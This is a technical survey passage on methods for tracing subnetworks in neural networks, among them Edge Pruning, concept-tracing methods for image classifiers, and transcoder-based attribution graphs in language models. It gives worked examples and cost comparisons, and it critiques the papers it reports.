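Information flow routes, a method Ferrando and Voita proposed in 2024, scores edges without gradients by comparing what a node receives along each edge with its total input. In the version Mueller and colleagues adapted for their benchmark, the raw score of an edge from u to v is the size of v's total input minus the size of what remains after subtracting u's contribution, or 0 if the result is negative. The size of a vector here is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Dividing the raw score by the sum of the raw scores of all edges into v gives the edge's final score.

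Suppose one node contributes (2, 1) to v's input and another contributes (1, 0), for a total of (3, 1), which has size 4. Subtracting the first contribution leaves (1, 0), with size 1, so its raw score is 4 − 1 = 3. Subtracting the second leaves (2, 1), with size 3, so its raw score is 4 − 3 = 1. Dividing each raw score by their sum gives final scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Because the scores into each node add up to 1, ranking them across the whole network would mean little. Mueller and colleagues instead build the subnetwork greedily from the output.

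Information flow routes need only one forward pass per example. But a large contribution to a node's input does not necessarily affect the behaviour under study. For example, a constant offset can make up most of the input and still be identical for "Mary" and "John". Because the method does not measure the behaviour, it cannot distinguish contributions that affect it from those that do not. In the benchmark, it generally did worse than the gradient methods.

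### Learning a mask

An attribution score measures the effect of one edge while all the others stay in place. Learning a mask changes all the edges together, so the value of keeping an edge depends on which others remain.

Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, was an early method of this kind. Conmy and colleagues tested a version that learns a mask over nodes and found that it did worse than ACDC. Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, learns a mask over edges instead. It uses the usual formula for activation patching, but during training each edge's mask value, z, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a node can receive a mixture of original and contrasting values.

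Training works by nudging numbers in the direction that reduces an error, and a strict on-off choice can't be nudged. Ordinary fractions can, but they may settle at values such as 0.5, which leave it unclear whether the edge belongs. Edge Pruning therefore uses a random gate. Each edge has one trainable number, θ, and at every step the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

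s = σ(⅔ log(u / (1 − u)) + θ)

z = 1.2s − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second line stretches that range slightly and cuts off the ends, so z is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. When θ is 0, z takes each of these values in about 3% of draws. When θ is 3, z is exactly 1 in about 71% of draws and almost never 0, and when θ is −3 these probabilities are swapped. For a given u, z changes smoothly with θ unless it has been cut off at 0 or 1, so the program can compute a gradient. Draws that are cut off give no gradient, but later draws usually do.

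The program also needs a reason to remove edges, since keeping all of them reproduces the model perfectly. If r is the share of edges removed so far and t the target, Edge Pruning adds the penalty

λ₁(t − r) + λ₂(t − r)²

While r is below t, the program increases λ₁ and λ₂, which raises the penalty for falling short. The target t starts at 0 and rises steadily. Bhaskar and colleagues often set its final value above 1, which r can never reach, so that the penalty still applies at the end.

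One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the full model on a batch of contrasting inputs and save every node's output. Run it on the original inputs and save its predictions.
2. Draw a random gate for every edge.
3. Run the model on the original inputs again, with each node receiving the mixture that the gates determine.
4. Add the KL divergence from the full model's predictions to the penalty.
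5. Run a backward pass, adjust each θ to reduce the total, and adjust λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it. The model's own weights stay fixed.

After 3,000 such steps on GPT-2 Small, the program rounds each mask value to 0 or 1, using a cutoff that leaves the average share of edges kept unchanged. Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to reach small subnetworks with edge gates alone, so they added a gate for each node that can switch off all its outgoing edges together.

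On a version of IOI with 30 sentence patterns, Edge Pruning found a subnetwork as faithful as ACDC's with fewer than half as many edges. Twelve runs from different random starting points produced different subnetworks that were about equally faithful, and any two typically shared only 50 to 70% of their combined edges. Training on all edges together also doesn't guarantee that redundant parts survive, because if either of two edges is enough, the penalty favours dropping one.

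Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), another mask method from 2024, uses a different random gate. Each edge has a trainable probability p. The gate takes a random value between 0 and 1 with probability p(1 − p) and is otherwise fully on or fully off. At p = 0.5, the gate is fully on in 37.5% of draws, fully off in 37.5%, and in between in the other 25%. Intermediate values become rare as p approaches 0 or 1. UGS adds a fixed penalty for keeping edges instead of aiming at a target.

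### Memory and the CodeLlama run

Masking every edge takes extra memory mainly because of the residual stream. An ordinary transformer has to keep only the running sum of its nodes' outputs. With a mask on every edge, each node needs its own mixture of all the earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately. The masks themselves take up little memory. GPT-2 Small needs only 32,491 of them, and even 3.9 million would fit in about 16 megabytes.

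For GPT-2 Small, this means storing 157 lists of 768 numbers for every token instead of one. Bhaskar and colleagues trained on batches of 32 sentences, each padded to 64 tokens. At four bytes per number, the separate outputs take about 1 gigabyte, and the outputs from the contrasting inputs take about another gigabyte. Intermediate results must also be stored for the backward pass, including the separate mixtures that enter the nodes. This fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but memory use grows quickly with the number of heads and the width of the residual stream.

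The largest model in the 2024 paper was CodeLlama-13B, more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one subnetwork when the prompt contained only an instruction and another when it contained three solved examples:

| Prompt | Edges kept, of about 3.9 million | Edges removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, subnetwork |
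|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1,041 | 99.97% | 82.0% | 79.25% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 99.96% | 89.25% | 87.25% |

Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours, and used 600 gigabytes of system memory. The two subnetworks shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt in largely the same way. Working out what a thousand edges do was difficult, and the researchers could interpret only small parts of the result.

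### What each method costs

The table shows the number of passes and the running time for each method on GPT-2 Small with 200 examples. The numbers of passes are calculated from the procedures and count each example separately, although a GPU can process many at once. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the times on one H100, for only three of the methods.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | What fills the memory | Time |
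|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of every edge | 6.5 million | none | one ordinary run and saved activations | not timed |
| ACDC | 6.5 million | none | one ordinary run and saved activations | 5.2 hours |
| Information flow routes | 200 | none | all node outputs | not timed |
| EAP | 400 | 200 | all node outputs and gradients | 21 seconds |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1,400 | 1,000 | the same as EAP | not timed |
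| EAP-IG, one layer at a time | about 12,000 | about 12,000 | the same as EAP | not timed |
| Edge Pruning | at least 96,000 | 96,000 | separate outputs and mixtures for every node | 46 minutes |

EAP was the fastest of the three timed methods but matched the full model least closely. With 96.6% of the edges removed by each method, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Only Edge Pruning did better than choosing between the two names at random, which would give 0.69. The comparison did not include EAP-IG.

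The ranking by time also changes with the number of examples. ACDC and EAP process every example, so doubling the number to 400 roughly doubled their times, to 11.3 hours for ACDC and 43 seconds for EAP. Edge Pruning runs for a fixed number of steps, so its time stayed about the same. With 100,000 examples, EAP took 3.4 hours and Edge Pruning 51 minutes, while ACDC was too slow to run. Some of the gap between EAP and Edge Pruning must come from the software, because EAP needs no more passes per example than Edge Pruning. A researcher could run EAP on a sample to save time, since its subnetworks were no more faithful with 100,000 examples than with 200.

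Some methods become impractical on larger models. In their 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week to run. Exact patching of every edge therefore has results for GPT-2 Small and the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, but not for Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. The same applies to optimal ablation, which trains a fixed stand-in value for each part before the search. UGS is missing for the two larger models because it did not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU, even with one example at a time. EAP and both versions of EAP-IG ran on all four models. Mueller and colleagues call the one-week limit arbitrary, and the memory limit applies to a single GPU. Edge Pruning had already run on a larger model in 2024, using 32 GPUs.

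## Tracing visual concepts through image classifiers

The searches described so far mostly start from a behaviour, such as preferring the right name. Researchers working on image classifiers more often start from a concept, such as "wheel" or "blue scales", and study how the network builds it up from layer to layer. It is easy to find single neurons that respond to a concept, but harder to work out which neurons or directions in one layer contribute to which in the next. Three methods from 2024 and 2025 trace these contributions in different ways, mainly in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

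### Linking clusters of image regions

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, developed the earliest of the three. The researcher supplies photographs of one class, a trained network and a list of layers to study. The program then takes three steps:

1. It divides each photograph into regions by grouping positions that have similar activations in the last chosen layer. It divides each of these regions again using the activations of the chosen layer before, and continues back to the earliest one.
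2. It blanks out everything outside each region, runs what remains through the network, and sorts the resulting activations in each layer into 25 clusters. It discards clusters that contain too few images. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.
3. It links concepts in different layers. A simple classifier learns to tell the earlier concept's regions from random images, which gives a direction for that concept. For each region of the later concept, the program uses gradients to check whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre.

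The weight of a link is the share of regions that pass this check. If 45 of 50 regions pass, the weight is 0.9. The program also repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images, and drops links whose weight does not differ statistically from 0.5, the value expected by chance. A weight of 0.9 means that the earlier concept's effect is nearly always in the right direction, but the effect may be tiny.

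The result is a graph of the concepts for one class. Kowal and colleagues show one for "tow truck" in VGG16, a network with 13 layers of filters. In the first layer, one concept covers oriented patterns and another covers the colour brown. Both contribute to a second-layer concept for green and brown patterns with a particular orientation. The eighth layer has concepts for wheels and for patches of asphalt, which combine into "wheel on the road" in the ninth. The last layer has one concept for tow trucks and one for their surroundings, including the road, trees, people and the car being towed. Both strongly influence the score for "tow truck".

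A graph of four layers took 15 minutes on average on one GPU, while a graph of all layers (three or four times as many) took 36 hours, or 144 times as long.

To test the concepts, Kowal and colleagues picked one at random in each of four layers and subtracted more and more of its direction from the activations. They did this for 50 ImageNet classes in five networks, including two transformers. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, so the networks use the concepts. The evidence for the links is weaker. Concepts with stronger paths to the class had a higher total logit for that class, but this total sums over all of a concept's regions, so it also tends to be higher for concepts with more regions.

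Neither test runs the network on the linked concepts alone. Each concept is a point in the activity of a whole layer, so the graph does not identify the filters that produce it. The graph therefore shows which concepts are related, but a researcher could not extract it and run it as a subnetwork.

### Working backwards through core neurons

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) links neurons instead, counting each filter in a layer as one neuron. The method starts with photographs that the network assigns to one class. It keeps each whole photograph and also cuts it into overlapping windows with half or a quarter of its width and height, which gives 1 + 9 + 49 = 59 patches per photograph and about 2,500 in total. The 50 patches that activate a neuron most strongly define that neuron's concept.

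A neuron's core neurons are the group of neurons in the preceding layer, up to a chosen size, whose removal changes this list of 50 patches the most. If removing one group leaves 30 of the original patches in the list and removing another leaves only 5, the second group is the better candidate. Testing every group is infeasible. The last layers of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, have 2,048 filters each, and there are about 4 × 10^39 ways to choose 16 filters from one such layer.

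NeurFlow replaces this search with 2,048 separate scores. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron in the preceding layer contributes to the target neuron on its 50 patches, and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute scores. It starts from the class logit, finds the logit's core neurons, then the core neurons of each of those, and so on towards the input. Like other one-at-a-time tests, it can miss neurons that matter only in combination.

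The program then groups the core neurons. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so the program first sorts each neuron's 50 patches into clusters of similar patches. Neurons with similar clusters go into the same group, and one neuron can belong to several groups. In the last block of ResNet50, Cao and colleagues found three groups for the class "bee", which respond to pink petals, green backgrounds and bees.

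Grouping reduces the number of combinations left to test. Sixteen neurons have 2^16 = 65,536 subsets, while three groups have only eight combinations, so a researcher could mask every one. Two layers with 16 core neurons each have up to 256 links between neurons, but only nine links between groups if each layer has three groups. However, the grouping comes after the scoring, so it does not reduce the computation needed to find the core neurons. Cao and colleagues give no total running time.

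They tested the method on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, another image classifier, using ImageNet's validation photographs. For each layer, they compared the core neurons with random groups of the same size in 15,000 cases. The core neurons nearly always changed the target neuron's list of patches more than the random groups did. This shows the scores are much better than chance, but 100 random groups per target neuron are far too few to show that no better group exists.

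A more demanding test, run on 50 classes, masked every neuron in the upper layers except the core ones. With up to 16 core neurons per target, the networks kept much more of their accuracy than with the same number of random neurons, though the results were unstable with four or eight. Masking the core neurons instead at one layer of GoogLeNet brought its accuracy close to zero, while masking random neurons there had little effect.

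The retention test is some evidence that the core neurons are sufficient in the layers it covers, though the layers below remained intact. In the same test, adding 50% more neurons made almost no difference in ResNet50 but improved accuracy by 25% in one layer of GoogLeNet, so the selection can be incomplete. There is also no reason to expect the selected set to be the smallest possible, because the researcher fixes the number of core neurons per target in advance.

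### Starting from a single picture

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) search in the opposite direction, from earlier layers to later ones, and need only one picture, called the query. The search begins at root neurons, which respond unusually strongly to the query. A neuron qualifies if the query is among the 500 images, in a collection of 50,000, that activate it most. Root neurons can be in any of the layers under study, and each one starts a separate subnetwork.

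Two scores determine whether to connect a neuron to one in the next layer. The neuron sensitivity score measures influence on the query. The program sets the source neuron to zero, records how far each neuron in the next layer drops, counts any rise as zero, and divides each drop by the total drop. If four neurons change by −3, −1, 0 and +2, their scores are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

The semantic flow score measures whether two neurons respond to similar images. It is the share of the source neuron's most activating images that are also among the target's. If 20 of the top 50 images are the same for both neurons, the score is 0.4. This second score is meant to exclude neurons that influence each other strongly but respond to unrelated things.

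The program keeps a connection only if its sensitivity score is exceptionally high compared with the other scores from the same source and its semantic flow score is above the average for the layer. It then repeats the procedure from each neuron it has added until it finds no more connections.

A picture of a scoreboard yielded 17 subnetworks in ResNet50, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock. For a peacock, one subnetwork ran from neurons that respond to broad areas of blue, through neurons for blue scales and textured blue surfaces, to neurons for blue patterns on decorative objects.

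The main computation is to ablate each neuron the search visits and recalculate only the next layer. The program also reuses results when two subnetworks overlap. Kwon and colleagues report no running time. They ablated source neurons one at a time because testing every combination was infeasible, so the method can miss redundant neurons.

The researchers tested the subnetworks by ablating all their neurons and comparing the result with ablating the same number of random neurons. They measured the average logit over 100 query images for convolutional networks, which are built from filters, and accuracy for transformers.

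| Network | Measurement | Intact network | Subnetworks ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | logit | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 |
| ResNet101 | logit | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 |
| VGG19 | logit | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | logit | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 |
| ViT | accuracy | 76.61% | 58.47% | 77.19% |
| Swin-T | accuracy | 81.92% | 36.92% | 81.34% |
| CLIP-ViT | accuracy | 62.19% | 23.78% | 59.75% |

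Kwon and colleagues take the large drops as evidence of faithfulness. The drops show that the network relies on these neurons, but the subnetworks were never run alone to test whether they are sufficient. The comparison with random neurons also favors the subnetworks, because root neurons are by definition unusually active on the query, so ablating them removes more activity. Ablating equally active neurons from outside the subnetworks would have been a stricter control.

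Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that one concept may be spread over several of their subnetworks, especially when the thresholds are strict. A subnetwork for "flag" may therefore contain only part of what the network uses to recognise flags.

### How the choice of images changes the result

All these methods define a concept by examples, so whatever the examples have in common can become part of the concept. This can be useful for finding features that different objects share. When Kwon and colleagues searched with pictures of a daisy and a peacock together, they found a subnetwork for a radiating pattern. With pictures of tanks, minibuses and moving vans, they found one for wheels.

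Photographs of a single class may share a background, and sometimes the network relies on it. Cao and colleagues examined pictures that ResNet50 had wrongly labelled "bee" and found that most strongly activated the groups of neurons for petals and green backgrounds. Masking these groups changed the predictions from "bee" to other classes, while masking random neurons had a negligible effect.

In other cases, the subnetwork includes parts that respond to the background because of which photographs the researcher picked. Anani and colleagues searched for a "digital watch" subnetwork in ResNet101 and found that the ordinary method included neurons that respond to hands and wrists. When they used random subsets of the photographs to certify neurons, they dropped many of these and kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dials. The new subnetwork was 34% smaller and had 26% higher accuracy.

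Anani and colleagues measure these accuracies only on images of each subnetwork's own class, so a subnetwork that answered "digital watch" to everything would score 100% on that class. Across 100 classes, the certified subnetworks averaged 95% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 78% for the full network. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, they scored 94% and the full network 7%. The subnetworks are good detectors of their class, but they do not reproduce the full network's behaviour, since they score so much higher.

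Using a single image avoids mixing different examples, but the resulting subnetwork describes only that image. For example, a link from "barking" to "dog" may be active for some pictures of dogs but not others (*"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, 2026). Subnetwork size can also vary greatly between images. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), the subnetworks for 3,000 individual images contained 16 to 643 learned features, with an average of 162.

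A contrasting image gives the researcher more control over what counts as the concept. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) adapts the greedy edge search of Conmy and colleagues to vision transformers, which process patches of a picture much as language models process tokens. It pairs each of 128 photographs of a class with a copy in which a program has replaced the object with plausible background. The search then substitutes activations from the copy. The original background is the same in both versions, so edges that carry only background information make no difference and the search removes them.

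Unlike Kwon and colleagues, they ran the subnetworks with all other edges patched. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, subnetworks with fewer than 10% of the edges kept nearly all of the model's accuracy on their class. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges to reach similar accuracy, though it takes far less computation.

The choice of photographs still mattered. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different samples of the same class, any two subnetworks shared 60 to 80% of their combined edges. They attribute the differences to redundancy in the network. Removing the object also hides any real dependence on the background. A search for "bee" using pairs of photographs with and without the bee would tend to leave out the petals and green leaves, even if the network uses them to recognise bees.

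## Tracing learned features through language models

When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a graph that includes it doesn't show which of them the network is using. NeurFlow addressed this by sorting each neuron's image patches into clusters. Researchers who study language models more often train a second, sparse model that rewrites the network's activity as a much larger set of features, few of them active at once, and then look for connections among the features instead of the neurons. Features are easier to name than neurons, but the second model takes a lot of computation to train and never reproduces the network's activity exactly.

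### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a short list of active features. If h is the list of activations, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, write the calculation as

f = TopK(ReLU(Wh + b), k)

ĥ = Df

The first line computes a strength for each feature and sets all but the k largest to zero. The second adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts W, b and D until the result, ĥ, is close to h.

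The limit on active features pushes the autoencoder towards specific ones. Suppose a layer has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). It can rebuild the activity (2, 2) from the first two features at strength 2 each, or from the third alone at about 2.86. If only one feature can be active (k = 1), it has to use the third. A pattern that occurs often therefore tends to get its own feature. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features in this way, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew.

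An autoencoder describes the activity at one place in the network, but finding a subnetwork also requires describing the computation between places. Thousands of neurons lie between the features before an MLP block and the features after it, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. A transcoder removes this obstacle by predicting the block's output from its input through a layer of sparse features. Each feature reads from one fixed direction and writes to one fixed direction.

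In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and every later layer. If a model carries information about "Texas" through ten layers, ordinary transcoders may need ten features to pass it along, which adds a long, uninformative chain to the graph. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it with a single feature.

All these models lose some information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A subnetwork of features needs autoencoders or similar models at several layers at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

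### One prompt, step by step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). An attribution graph shows how features influenced one another, and the output, on a single prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The procedure has six steps:

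1. Build a replacement model by swapping every MLP block for a cross-layer transcoder. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record how strongly each attention head draws on each position, and the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream. Freeze both at these values.
3. At every layer and position, compare the real MLP output with the transcoder's version and add the difference back as an error node. On this prompt, the replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
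4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, token embedding and error node on every later feature and on the output.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and gives up about a fifth of the total influence.
6. Group similar features, label the groups by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

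For the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital city. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". A weaker route leads directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using "Texas" as an intermediate step.

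The freezing in the second step makes the fourth one simple. With attention and rescaling fixed, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear, so contributions just add up. To take invented numbers, suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 3 and writes (0.2, 0.5) to the residual stream. An attention head copies this to a later position with a frozen weight of 0.6, where a "Texas" feature reads in the direction (1, 2). The weight of the edge is

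3 × 0.6 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.16

The edges into the "Texas" feature, plus a constant, add up to exactly the input that the feature receives. The response here is linear by construction, whereas edge attribution patching has to assume that the network responds linearly. The approximation here comes from using the replacement model in place of the original network.

Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information the heads carried but not why they attended where they did. This matters little in the Dallas example. In the IOI task, however, much of the computation keeps the name mover heads from attending to "John". A graph with frozen attention would show "Mary" being copied to the output, but not why "Mary" was copied instead of "John".

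Error nodes are the other gap, because they have no incoming edges and any influence that starts at one is unexplained. Without them, the replacement for an 18-layer model built with Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

### Training, tracing and reading

Researchers train the feature model once for each language model and can reuse it for every prompt. The feature model is much larger if its features write across layers. Uddin and colleagues used 6,144 features per layer for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide. Each feature in an ordinary transcoder has one list of 768 weights for reading and one for writing, so 12 transcoders have about 113 million weights. If every feature also writes to all later layers, the total is about 425 million, or 3.6 times the size of GPT-2 Small. The number of writing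 lists grows with the square of the number of layers. For Llama-70B, with 80 layers and 65,536 features in each, a full cross-layer transcoder would have about 1.8 trillion weights, 25 times as many as the language model.

Tracing must be repeated for each prompt. One backward pass from a feature computes the effects of everything before it on that feature, so a graph with 5,000 active features takes about 5,000 backward passes. The program can batch these passes and skip features with little influence on the output. Edge attribution patching needs only one backward pass per example, but it scores only effects on the output and produces no feature-to-feature weights.

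Reading the graph has been the slowest part. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding one took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues judged that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At three hours per graph, a researcher would spend about 12 hours for each informative graph, or less if they gave up early on the others. A language model can write the feature descriptions instead, but the computation required then grows with the number of features.

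### Pruning before interpreting

One way to reduce that computation is to describe only the features that matter for the behaviour. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, April 2026) scored features with a version of attribution patching and had a language model describe only the highest-scoring ones. The experiments used existing cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, so they did not include the compute needed to train transcoders.

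The score is the change in a feature's strength between the original and the contrasting input, multiplied by the estimated total effect of one unit of the feature on the output through the layers it writes to. If the strength changes by 2, and one unit would change the output by 0.3 through one layer and −0.1 through another, the score is 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all features, as in edge attribution patching.

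Chen and colleagues also tried patching features one at a time, which worked poorly because other features made up for the missing one. On average, only 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any measurable effect by themselves, so beyond the first 200 or so, this method was choosing at random.

To catch features that matter in combination, a second version of the score adds a bonus for synergy. If M is how much of the behaviour a set of features restores, the synergy of features a and b is

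M(a and b) − M(a) − M(b)

If feature a restores 0.1, feature b restores 0.2 and the two together restore 0.45, the synergy is 0.15. Testing all pairs would take too long, so the program pairs only the features near the cutoff with eight already selected features each, and uses the median synergy.

One feature kept this way in Llama-3.2-1B responds to words that begin with J. It ranked just too low to keep by itself, but it had a synergy of 0.156 with a later feature for given names, which suggests that the model uses the initial as a cue that "Jacob" is a name. Its synergy with a feature specifically for "Jacob" was −0.375, as expected if the two carry overlapping information. The bonus ignores negative values, so redundancy with another feature does not count against a candidate.

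On IOI, 50 features chosen with the synergy bonus matched the full model about as closely as 75 chosen without it. The KL divergence was 1.22 for both in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.82 with 50 features and 0.81 with 75. The paper's headline cost saving of 33% is inferred from having a third fewer features to describe, not measured, and it leaves out the extra runs needed to test pairs. The limit of 50 also applies to each prompt separately, so the total number of different features to describe depends on how many the prompts share.

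The more basic saving comes from pruning at all. Choosing active features at random took about 4,000 of them to match the full model as closely as the 100 with the highest scores. Even so, the small sets recover only part of the behaviour, as their average faithfulness on IOI shows:

| Model | Selection | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | score only | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
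| Llama-3.2-1B | with synergy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B | score only | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | with synergy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The results for Gemma-2-2B also varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of about 0.4. The synergy bonus stops helping at 200 features, and Chen and colleagues recommend the plain score for sets of 400 or more. They concentrated on sets of at most 200 because people struggle to understand larger ones. A set of 50 features accounts for roughly a third of the behaviour.

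### Searching in groups

Uddin and colleagues (January 2026) tried to reduce the search itself on much larger models. Unlike Anthropic's transcoders, each of theirs rebuilds the activity of its own layer and predicts which features will be active in the next one.

The program measures how strongly features in neighbouring layers are linked by multiplying the strength of the earlier feature by the gradient of the later one. It merges strongly linked features into groups, then keeps merging those into larger groups until few remain. It then searches from the largest groups down. A separate neural network, trained on known subnetworks, predicts which large groups belong to the subnetwork, and the program searches inside only those. If every group splits into ten, five levels are enough for the 73,728 features of GPT-2 Small. Finally, the program ablates the chosen features one at a time and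 drops any whose ablation makes no difference.

The main test was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 113. The score was the subnetwork's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Features | Edges | Share of accuracy kept | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 | 341 | 97% | 3 minutes |
| Pythia-1.4B | 124 | 1,847 | 91% | 21 minutes |
| Llama-7B | 198 | 3,412 | 87% | 75 minutes |
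| Llama-70B | 347 | 8,923 | 82% | 7.9 or 28.4 hours |

On GPT-2 Small, ACDC took 39 minutes to find a subnetwork of 52 nodes that kept 95% of the accuracy. ACDC ran out of memory on Pythia-1.4B.

Some of these results are inconsistent or unclear. The two times for Llama-70B come from different tables in the same paper, one giving 28,400 seconds (about 7.9 hours) and the other 28.4 hours. Another table gives a relative time of 0.3 for the method without its hierarchy. If that column shows time rather than speed, the hierarchy, which is the method's central idea, makes the search slower. The paper also compares its subnetworks with the result of a four-hour "exhaustive" search of GPT-2 Small. No program could try every subset of even the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks in that time, so "exhaustive" must mean something else.

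The claim about complexity is also weaker than it sounds. Uddin and colleagues prove that their search takes on the order of n² log n steps for n features, and contrast this with the 2^n subsets an exhaustive search would try. But an exhaustive search would find the smallest subnetwork, while theirs does not guarantee anything about size, so the theorem does not conflict with the hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues.

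Reporting a subnetwork's accuracy as a fraction of the full model's can also make the subnetwork look better than it is. In WinoGrande, one of the language tasks, the model must choose which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, so guessing is right half the time. If a full model scores 60%, a subnetwork that guesses keeps 83% of its accuracy. The subnetworks kept 81 to 86% on this task, which means little without the accuracies themselves.

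Uddin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their graphs leave out attention, a serious omission for tasks that depend on links between words. The transcoders fail to account for 15 to 20% of the variation in the activity they reconstruct, and nobody knows whether that portion includes useful computation. The researchers also doubt that a person could make sense of 347 features and 8,923 edges. The Llama-70B run is open to further doubt because it used only 100 million tokens of training text, which is very little for the number of weights involved. Predicting 65,536 features from 65,536 others takes 4.3 billion weights for each pair of neighbouring layers, or about 340 billion in total.

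### The case for neurons

These feature models would be unnecessary if neurons were good enough units. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for subnetworks as autoencoder features, and built a gradient-based method for tracing subnetworks directly through neurons. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues had also found autoencoder features no better than neurons. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire brought the argument to a much wider audience on 15 October 2026, when he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

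Cammarata, who helped make the original case against interpreting networks neuron by neuron, now thinks researchers misread some of the early evidence. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as evidence of superposition, but no later neuron recovers the car feature from the dog neurons. Flaws in the architecture were the reason almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

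On this account, most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with a single job and expanded from it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might well call the combination arbitrary.

Neurons in recent language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata cautions that these shares depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

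Goodfire followed this with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero on every forward pass, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one dominant role.

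AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since the description "names of American states" would do nearly as well as "Colorado" for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Predicting the strength of the activation at each token is harder. When Tigges and colleagues replaced strong activations with such predictions, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

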